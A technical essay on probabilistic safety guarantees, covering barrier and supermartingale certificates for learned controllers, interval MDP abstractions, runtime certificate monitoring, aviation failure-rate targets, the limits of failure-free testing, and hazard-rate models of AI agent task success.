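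Using more digits only moves the problem to smaller failure probabilities. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the failure probability is 1.5 × 10⁻²³. A program that computes it as one minus the probability of staying on the track returns exactly zero, because standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

*FAUST²* (2014) presents software that turns a continuous process into a finite one with a stated error. If the error per step is at most E, the error over N steps is at most EN. Smaller cells reduce E, which keeps the total error manageable over a limited time. But Tkachev and Abate point out that the linear growth prevents the direct use of such methods over an infinite horizon.

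Using cells can give a wrong answer even when no probability is involved. The cart on the sloping track, with pushes of up to 0.4, can stay safe for certain only within 0.5 of the middle. Suppose a program uses cells of width 0.2 and tests only the centre of each. From the centre of the outermost cell, at 0.9, full braking and the worst push take the cart to 0.98, which is still in the same cell. The program therefore classifies the whole track as safe. But a cart at 1.0, in that same cell, could end up at 1.1, beyond the wall.

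### Sound abstractions and interval models

An abstraction is sound for this purpose if every cell that it certifies is really safe. It has to include every move that is possible from any point in a cell. With cells of width 0.2, a sound version of the sloping-track model deletes every cell, which is too cautious but not dangerous. With cells of width 0.1 it recovers the whole safe interval from −0.5 to 0.5. But cells multiply quickly, since 20 per coordinate makes 64 million for a system with six coordinates. (The certificates in the next section avoid cells altogether.)

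*Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) builds a finite game in which an opponent represents the uncertainty and a random player represents chance. Solving the game gives a set of states from which the continuous system can meet its goal with probability one. The set may omit some such states, but it contains no others.

Interval models also keep numerical information. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability, and the analysis uses the worst case within those limits. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) explains that abstractions that give each transition a single probability usually track the error separately and add it at the end, which makes the guarantees more conservative.

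For safety with probability one, it matters most whether a transition's probability interval includes zero. An engineer can run the deletion algorithm twice. The first run treats a transition as possible if its upper limit is above zero, and the cells that survive are certainly safe. The second run treats a transition as possible only if its lower limit is above zero, and the cells it deletes are certainly not safe. If the cart's interval for a crash is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, both runs delete every cell. If it is 0 to 10⁻⁶, the first run deletes every cell and the second deletes none, so the two runs don't determine whether any cell is safe.

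Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model stable if every transition's probability has either a lower limit above zero or an upper limit of zero. The two runs then agree, and the analysis is the same as for an ordinary Markov decision process. In an unstable model, the worst case can give some transitions probability zero, so the problem becomes a game. Their program handled stable drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions, and the yes-or-no analysis took relatively little of the computing time.

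Bahmani and colleagues also state that models learned through reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because they assign every observed transition a positive probability. But such a model is stable only if unobserved transitions have an upper probability limit of zero, and setting that limit to zero is the same mistake as dropping small probabilities. Suppose an engineer recorded 10,000 moves from each of the flat track's 20 cells, always aiming for the middle. There is an 89 per cent chance that the records would contain no crash, in which case the algorithm would declare the whole track safe.

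## Learned controllers with supermartingale certificates: bounds on failure over limited and unlimited time

The deletion algorithm for grid worlds needs a finite list of states, which becomes impractically long when a system has many coordinates. Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network controller that acts on continuous measurements such as angles and speeds. For such systems, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose expected change from one step to the next they can use to prove a bound on the failure probability without computing the probability itself.

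### Ville's inequality

Suppose a gambler starts with £1, cannot go into debt and never gets favourable odds. The probability that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1/20, whatever the bets and however long the game lasts. The gambler's fortune is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. The 1/20 bound is a special case of Ville's inequality.

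A barrier certificate B assigns such a fortune to every state of a machine. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) is at least 0 for every state x.
- B(x) is at least 1 for every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

The probability that the machine ever fails is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

To prove this, we freeze the machine at the moment it fails. The expected value of B still never rises, so after T steps it is at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 on every run that has failed by then and at least 0 on every other run, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most B(x₀). Since this holds for every T, the same bound applies to unlimited time.

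If the expected value of B can rise by up to c per step, the same argument gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

This bound passes 1 sooner or later. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, also give a geometric version. Let h = 1 − B, and suppose that from every safe state the expected next value of h is at least α·h(x), for some α between 0 and 1. Then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ 1 − αᵀ·h(x₀).

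This bound equals the failure probability of a machine that survives the start with probability h(x₀) and then has a constant hazard of 1 − α. It stays below 1 for every finite T but approaches 1 as T grows.

### Two certificates for one system

Consider the system

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the system starts at zero.

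The simplest certificate is B(x) = x². Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.04, so its expected increase is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.04. The bound on the probability of failure within T steps is 0.04T, which reaches 1 after 25 steps.

A better choice is B(x) = exp(6.25(x² − 1)), which is 1 at the edges of the safe set and only 0.0019 in the middle. For Gaussian noise, its expected next value is √2·exp(3.125x² − 6.25). The expected rise is again largest at x = 0, where it gives c = (√2 − 1)·exp(−6.25), or about 8 × 10⁻⁴. This bound reaches 1 after about 1,250 steps.

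The true hazard is much lower. After a few steps the position has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the edges are 4.3 standard deviations away and the hazard is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per step.

| Steps | Bound from x² | Bound from the exponential, B(x₀) + cT | Bound from the exponential, geometric version | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | none | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.0015 |
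| 1,000 | none | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | none | none | 0.9997 | 0.14 |

All these bounds are correct, but even the exponential certificate overstates the hazard by a factor of about 50. Raising the constant 6.25 to about 8.25 gives the best certificate of this form, which lasts about 4,400 steps. The actual probability that the system has failed by then is only about 6 per cent.

### Why no certificate gives a lifetime bound under persistent noise

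Under this noise the system is certain to fail eventually, by the same argument as for the cart between two walls. By Ville's inequality, the probability of failure is at most B(x₀) for any function B that meets the three conditions, so B(x₀) must be at least 1.

The third condition fails at the safe state where B is lowest. Suppose its value there is m, and m is below 1. The next state may be safe, in which case B is at least m, or unsafe, in which case B is at least 1. Gaussian noise gives the unsafe states some probability, so the expected next value is above m, which breaks the condition. Using a larger neural network or searching longer does not change this.

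So certificates for persistent noise have to allow a rise c, or a factor α below 1, and their guarantee weakens with time. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, note that researchers first used barrier certificates for unlimited time and later extended them to finite horizons, because most practical systems can hardly stay safe over unlimited time.

### Lifetime bounds when the noise fades

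When the noise is proportional to the state, the lowest point of B can be a rest point without noise, so the third condition can hold everywhere. One of Chen and colleagues' test systems is

x(t+1) = (w(t) − 0.5)·x(t),

with w(t) spread evenly between −1 and 1, a safe set of |x| ≤ 1 and a start at −0.9. The expected next value of x² is 0.583x², so B(x) = x² limits the lifetime failure probability to 0.81.

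Chen and colleagues computed an exact failure probability of 0.2321 over 50 steps. The first step alone accounts for 0.194 of this, because the system starts so close to the edge. Almost no risk remains after step 50. By then the expected value of x² is below 2 × 10⁻¹², and Ville's inequality, applied from that step onwards, gives the same bound on the probability of any later failure.

For the cart with proportional noise, using |x|^5.2, whose expected value still never rises, lowers the bound from 0.81 to 0.58. Much of the remaining gap comes from runs that land well beyond the edge, where B is far above 1 but is counted as only 1 in the proof.

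A valid supermartingale certificate can greatly overstate the probability of failure. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, by Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, uses the continuous-time example dx = −0.5x dt − 0.2x dW, where W is Brownian motion. By Itô's lemma, the drift of x² is −0.96x², so x² is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever reaching 1 from a start at 0.5 is at most 0.25. But |x|^26 has zero drift, and a continuous path cannot jump past 1, so the true probability is 0.5^26, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound from x² is about 17 million times higher.

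Ghanbarpour and colleagues also use the rate at which a certificate decreases. In the example, the probability that the state is beyond 1 at time t is at most 0.25·exp(−0.96t), which is 0.2 per cent at t = 5. This bound applies to each time separately. The bound for the whole period is still 0.25, because most of the certified risk comes early in the run.

### Searching for polynomial certificates

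For systems with polynomial laws of motion, a computer can search for a polynomial B. Certain expressions must never be negative, such as B itself, or B(x) + c minus the expected next value of B. The search can guarantee this by requiring each expression to be a sum of squares of polynomials, and convex optimisation can find such sums efficiently.

Chen and colleagues explain that the search approximates the exact failure probability, which can in principle be computed backwards from the end of the horizon. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state. In a safe state with t steps left, it is the average, over the possible next states, of the failure probability with t − 1 steps left. A certificate is a simple formula whose value stays above this probability at every stage. Chen and colleagues found that the usual conditions on certificates are stricter than necessary in unsafe states, and relaxed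 them. The new bounds were tighter for the system with proportional noise, but identical to the best earlier ones for a random walk with Gaussian noise.

If a search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or the certificate may need a different form. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, narrows this ambiguity for systems driven by Brownian motion. The exact exit probability solves a partial differential equation, which Xue replaces with inequalities that a certificate depending on both state and time can satisfy. If the exit probability is strictly below the permitted level from every starting state, a polynomial certificate exists, and a search through increasingly high degrees will find it.

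The theorem requires noise in every direction, a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, and a finite horizon. Even with the theorem, a failed search does not prove that the system is unsafe, because a search at the next degree might have succeeded.

High-degree polynomials take a lot of computation. A polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients in two coordinates, 924 in six and 18,564 in twelve. Designing a controller at the same time as the polynomial is even harder, as it was for robust barrier functions. Ghanbarpour and colleagues solve a series of convex problems, which is not guaranteed to converge.

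### Neural certificates: a learner and a verifier

Neural networks can represent certificates that polynomials of manageable size cannot. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee train one network as the controller and another as the certificate. The system must, with probability at least p, reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one.

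The certificate is a function V called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 at each step. For p = 0.99, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the machine can fail, and by Ville's inequality the probability of such a rise is at most 0.01. The expected decrease of at least ε ensures that the machine cannot stay forever outside both the target and the unsafe states.

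Training does not prove that a network meets these conditions, so the method alternates between two programs:

1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of sample states.
2. The verifier lays a fine grid over the state space and calculates an upper limit on the expected next value of V at each grid point. It accepts a point only if V falls by more than a margin that covers every state nearby.
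3. If the check fails somewhere, the learner adds the failing points to its samples and trains again.

The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how steeply the networks and the law of motion can change. If the combined change in V and its expected next value is at most 10 per unit of distance, and no state is more than 0.001 from a grid point, a margin of 0.01 is enough. The proof then covers every state, including those the learner never sampled.

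The verifier also requires a known noise distribution. The method assumes that the noise components are independent, so that the verifier can divide the noise into cells of known probability and use the worst value of V in each cell. Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, including an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance problem.

The guarantee has no time limit, even if the noise persists, because it only covers the machine until it reaches the target. A guarantee for the machine's whole lifetime would also need the target region to lie in an absorbing set of safe states, which the system never leaves once it enters.

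High thresholds are harder to verify. For p = 0.999999, V has to reach one million in the unsafe region, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2025) therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they verified thresholds as high as 0.999999.

Grids still limit how many coordinates the method can handle, as cells did for the finite models. A four-dimensional grid with sides of length 2 and a spacing of 0.001 needs 16 trillion points. A verifier can use a coarser grid where V falls by a larger amount, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

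### Certificates from value functions

Many reinforcement learning programs already estimate a value function, the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead discounted by a factor of γᵗ. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function contains a certificate when the reward is suitable.

For example, suppose a robot keeps returning to a charger with probability one and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. With discount factor γ, the value function V is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the difference W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is never negative. On the way to the charger, the expected value of W falls at every step. If the robot takes at most H steps on average to reach the charger from any state, it falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step.

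This fall can be too small to check with an approximate value function. For γ = 0.9 and H = 300, the formula guarantees a fall of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step. With γ = 0.99 it is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so giving more weight to distant rewards makes the certificate easier to verify.

Abate and colleagues confirmed their results on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly. In a larger system, the program would only estimate this function, and a verifier would still have to check the conditions.

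The method certifies properties that hold with probability one, such as "the robot returns to the charger infinitely often". It first requires an absorbing set. Proving safety as well requires that this set lie inside the safe set, which is impossible for a cart under persistent Gaussian noise.

### Models with unknown parameters

A model may have the right form but contain constants that nobody has measured precisely, such as the friction of a floor. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) treat each unknown constant as an extra state coordinate that never changes. An ordinary certificate for the enlarged system then covers every value of the constant in a chosen range.

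For the system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), suppose the engineer knows only that the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most 0.2. The certificate x² gives the bound σ²T for each σ, and therefore 0.04T for the whole range.

Mallik and Žikelić also divide the range into values for which some controller can meet the requirement and values for which none can. In their running example, the state has to climb from about 2 to 90 with probability at least 0.9. At each step, the controller can add up to 0.6 to the state, and an unknown constant between −1 and 1 is also added. When that constant is −1, the state drifts away from the goal even if the controller always adds the full 0.6.

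Their controllers are formulas that include the unknown constants, so they can only be used once somebody has measured those constants. The guarantee therefore does not automatically extend to a machine that has to work them out while it runs. Each constant also adds a coordinate, which increases the computation needed to find the certificate.

### Certified bounds and simulated failure rates

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* compares certified bounds with simulations. A four-legged robot walks along a corridor and fails if it strays more than half a metre from the middle. At each step a Gaussian disturbance shifts it sideways, and a safety filter corrects its movement. The researchers built several filters from different information about the disturbance, each meant to keep the failure probability at or below 10 per cent per step. Over 20 steps, this guarantees a failure probability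 of at most 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

With each filter, well under 88 per cent of the 400 simulated runs failed. The paper attributes the gap to limited knowledge of the noise, a loose inequality for curved functions, and a condition that treats each state separately instead of following whole paths.

But 88 per cent is such a weak guarantee that it is almost impossible not to meet. In one set of runs, where the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.06 metres, a robot with no filter would, by a rough calculation, have failed about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison confirms that the bounds are very conservative, but it hardly tests whether the filters meet the conditions of their certificates.

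The researchers also tested a real robot on a slippery, sloping ramp. With a filter based on 5,000 recorded disturbances, the robot stayed within its limits in four of five attempts. One failure in five attempts is consistent with a true failure probability anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

A different inequality can reduce the conservatism. Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with one by Freedman, which uses the variance of h as well as its expected value. Suppose the expected value of h never falls, its standard deviation is at most σ per step, and h never ends a step more than d below its expected value. With λ = h(x₀)/d and v = σ²T/d², the probability of failure within T steps is at most

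(v/(λ + v))^(λ+v) · e^λ.

Suppose h starts at 5 and never exceeds 10, with σ = 0.1 and d = 1. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure by 0.5 over any horizon. Freedman's inequality gives a much tighter bound of 0.003 over 100 steps, but a looser bound of 0.88 over 10,000 steps.

Freedman's inequality also works when h has no maximum, such as when h is the distance from an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues used it to bound the probability of collision for a simulated two-legged robot, and compared the bound with 5,000 runs. The inequality requires d to be finite, so it does not apply directly to Gaussian noise.

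### When the noise distribution is unknown

Every expected value in a certificate depends on the noise distribution. If the real noise in x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t) has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.2, it adds 0.0625 to the expected value of x² at each step instead of 0.04, and the certified bound is wrong.

One remedy is to use a condition that depends only on the mean and variance, such as the one in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. To keep the failure probability at or below δ per step, the expected value of h must exceed its required level by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. For δ = 0.1 this is 3 standard deviations. But a failure bound of 1 per cent over 20 steps needs δ = 0.0005, which raises the margin to about 45 standard deviations. If the engineer knew that h was Gaussian, a margin of 3.3 standard deviations would be enough for the same δ.

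Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use recorded disturbances instead. They know the law of motion exactly and assume that the disturbances are independent, come from one distribution and stay within a bounded set. Their strongest method looks for a set of states that none of the recorded disturbances can push the system out of. Let m be the number of coefficients in the certificate, and let ε be the permitted failure probability per step. The method needs

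(2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

recorded disturbances. If it finds a set, the system stays inside for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, from every state in the set. The calculation has a confidence of 1 − δ, since an unlucky sample could mislead it.

Certifying a failure probability of at most 1 per cent over 100 steps, with 99.9 per cent confidence, takes about 700,000 disturbance samples for a polynomial of degree 6 in two coordinates and 18.5 million for one in six coordinates. For one hour at ten steps a second, even the two-coordinate polynomial needs 250 million samples, which would take 290 days to record.

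More data can also make the search fail, because every recorded disturbance adds a condition, including the rare large ones. Wu and colleagues warn that the certified set may therefore be very small or empty. Their alternative requires only that the average of B over the recorded disturbances, plus a margin τ for sampling error, does not rise too much. This is easier to satisfy, but for general non-linear systems the guarantee covers only one step from one fixed state. The certified failure probability is also never below τ, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/τ². With the other constants in the formula equal to 1, a margin of 0.01 requires about 330,000 samples, and a margin of one in a million requires about 33 trillion.

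Wu and colleagues also question a step in several earlier data-driven methods. Those methods take an inequality that holds for a certificate chosen in advance and apply it to one chosen to fit the data. The inequality is not guaranteed to hold in that case, because a certificate chosen this way may fit the sampled data better than it fits the system as a whole.

### Monitoring a certificate in operation

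A certificate can also become invalid after deployment, for example when a motor wears out. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects this by betting against the certificate. A single rise in B doesn't show that the certificate is invalid, because a supermartingale only has to avoid rising on average. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and gains when B changes by more than the certificate allows on average. As long as the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off falsely.

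In one example, a robot moves towards a target but slips backwards in a quarter of its steps. If the program stakes half its wealth each time, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the robot starts slipping in half of its steps, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In one test, cutting the controller's strength by 5 per cent violated the certificate at every step, but three versions of the monitor each raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. With a 20 per cent cut, they raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the version.

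Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates under changed dynamics. A monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent for the other two versions. This weighting helps because a certificate may fail in only one part of the state space while B still falls on average over the whole run.

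## One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours: failure rates in place of certainty

An airliner has thousands of parts that can break, and unlike a car, it cannot stop in flight to end the danger. Regulators therefore set a permitted failure rate for each dangerous condition that its systems could cause, such as the loss of all flight controls, instead of asking for proof that the airliner will never fail.

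A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. US rules require every such condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and allows a factor of three either way for uncertainty in the calculation. The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, uses the same terms. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator also plans to apply the figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

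### Where the number came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. It concluded that a new design should have fewer than one accident caused by its systems per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this total was impractical, the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

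The figure of 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft in service have been acceptably safe.

Besides a low failure rate, the guidance requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however rare engineers calculate it to be. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers must also deal with latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. If experience indicates that a condition can occur, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is not enough.

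A manufacturer also cannot make a brief risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. If a condition matters only during landing, the limit applies to each landing, however long the flight was.

### From an hourly rate to the life of a fleet

If the hazard is a constant λ per hour, the probability of surviving T hours is

P(τ > T) = exp(−λT),

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ the mean is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

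In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. This figure assumes about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year. The table uses the same fleet, and its last column assumes that all 100 conditions just meet the limit.

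| Exposure | Flight hours | One condition at 10⁻⁹ | 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-hour flight | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One aircraft for 30 years | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 aircraft for a year | 3.3 million | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 aircraft for 30 years | 100 million | 0.095 | 0.99995 |

The guidance describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. That is a fair description of any single condition in this fleet, but not of all 100 together, which would cause an expected ten catastrophes over the 30 years if each occurred at the limit. In practice many conditions have rates far below the limit, and the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

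### Calculating the mean time to failure

Few single parts fail as rarely as once in a billion hours, so aircraft rely on backups. For example, a flight computer might have two channels, either of which can do the whole job. In each hour, a working channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵. If one channel has failed, mechanics restore it with probability 0.1 per hour, so a repair takes ten hours on average. The computer fails if the second channel fails before the first is restored.

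Let m₂ be the mean time to failure with both channels working, and m₁ the mean with only one. Each mean equals one hour plus the average of the means from the states that may follow, with zero for failure. Leaving out the tiny chance that both channels break in the same hour, this gives

m₂ = 1 + 0.99998·m₂ + 0.00002·m₁,

m₁ = 1 + 0.1·m₂ + 0.89999·m₁.

The solution is m₂ = 500,150,000 hours and m₁ = 500,100,000 hours. The hazard is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 1/5,000 of each channel's failure rate and within the factor of three that the guidance allows.

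The same method works for any Markov chain with finitely many states in which failure is certain sooner or later. If Q is the matrix of transition probabilities among the working states, the vector m of mean times solves

(I − Q)m = 1,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 stands for a column of ones.

The example also shows why latent failures have their own rule. If a broken channel goes unnoticed and mechanics restore it only after 1,000 hours on average, the mean time to failure drops to about 5 million hours, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

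### Same mean, different early risk

The two means, m₂ and m₁, differ by only 0.01 per cent, but a computer that starts with a single working channel has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ of failing in its first 100 hours, more than 500 times the figure of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for one that starts with both. Most computers that start with one channel get the other back and then last as long as those that started with both, so the higher early risk barely affects the mean. That risk matters a great deal to passengers on the next flight, so the guidance notes that flights with equipment known to be broken may need time limits.

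Manufacturing defects have a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of units have a defect that makes them fail after ten hours on average, and the rest last slightly over a million hours. The mean lifetime of all units can equal that of a product with a constant hazard of one in a million per hour. But 1 per cent of the first product's units fail within 100 hours, compared with 0.01 per cent of the second's.

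### Why survivors settle into a steady hazard

A computer that starts with one channel has a hazard of 10⁻⁵ in its first hour. If it survives for five days, its hazard is within 2 per cent of the long-run value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, because by then it has almost certainly been repaired.

The same thing happens in far more complicated machines. *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain* (Byl and Tedrake, 2008) studies two simple models of walking on randomly generated ground. The rimless wheel is a hub with stiff spokes that tips from one spoke to the next, and the compass gait is a pair of legs joined at the hip. On such ground these walkers may not meet the strict conditions for stability, but they can still walk for very long periods. This behaviour is called "metastable", meaning that it looks stable for a long time but eventually ends.

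After a few steps, walkers that are still upright have much the same spread of speeds and postures whether they started well or badly, so they have much the same chance of falling at the next step. Suppose each step halves the effect of the start, and the long-run chance of falling is one in 100,000 per step. After ten steps, about a thousandth of that effect is left, while the average walk lasts about 100,000 steps.

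For a finite chain, the probability of surviving n steps is typically a sum of the form

P(τ > n) = c₁ρ₁ⁿ + c₂ρ₂ⁿ + …,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of Q, from largest to smallest in size. The later terms die away faster than the first, which leaves a constant hazard of 1 − ρ₁. How quickly it becomes constant depends on the ratio of ρ₂ to ρ₁. For the flight computer, ρ₁ is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and ρ₂ is about 0.9, so the influence of the starting state shrinks by a tenth every hour.

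This justifies the exponential formula for a system that recovers from small upsets much faster than it fails, but not for a part that wears out, because the part's condition keeps changing and its hazard keeps rising. The long-run hazard can also be very sensitive to the strength of the disturbances, as the exit times under Gaussian noise were.

### What failure-free testing can establish

If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours of testing is exp(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. A test of T hours without a failure therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below 3/T. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 900 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

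Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion from the Bayesian side, where a tester starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it. For a tester who starts out with no useful knowledge, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

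t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of lasting the 100,000 hours of an aircraft's life. A tester can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident, and would need good reasons for it.

A good record with earlier products is only a weak reason to trust the next one. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all ten of its attempts, the corresponding formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), puts the chance that the next program will also be sufficiently reliable at 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that it will fall short.

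### Fixing faults and adding backup programs

Testing also finds faults that programmers can fix, and the improvement from past fixes may help predict a program's future reliability. Butler and Finelli tried to make such predictions from published data on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

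Faults that cause frequent errors tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

The remaining option is to try redundancy in software, as with the two hardware channels. Engineers can test a single channel for a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour by running many copies for a total of 300,000 failure-free hours, then calculate the rate for the pair. For software, separate teams write several versions of a program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, at least two fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸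 per hour.

All of this depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Versions can fail together because separate teams can make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for everyone.

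Confirming independence by testing would take about as long as the test that the calculation was meant to avoid. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a team that then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

### Driverless cars and the human fatality rate

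Road deaths are much more frequent per hour of exposure than catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, so we can learn more about them from testing. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of 3/T, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher than this. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

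A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet that was truly 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need roughly six billion miles for an even chance of proving it. These estimates come from Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, which gives a range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. They conclude that test driving before release cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

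When that study appeared in 2016, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, this would have ruled out only death rates above about 200 times the human rate. Waymo alone passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. That distance with no deaths would rule out rates above 2.8 times the human rate. Injuries are a more useful measure at this scale because human drivers cause about 77 per 100 million miles.

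Most of that mileage came from carrying passengers, so the public took part in the test. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, but developers change the software and start operating in new cities.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Researchers have also used a constant hazard to model AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, a research organisation, gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared their success with the time people needed for each task. In early 2025 the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes.

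Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. If a task is a chain of steps and any failed step ruins the whole, doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model predicts that the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is 0.32 times the half-life. METR's figure for Claude was 0.25, reasonably close given the noise in the data.

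Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1. The leading ones were between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026.

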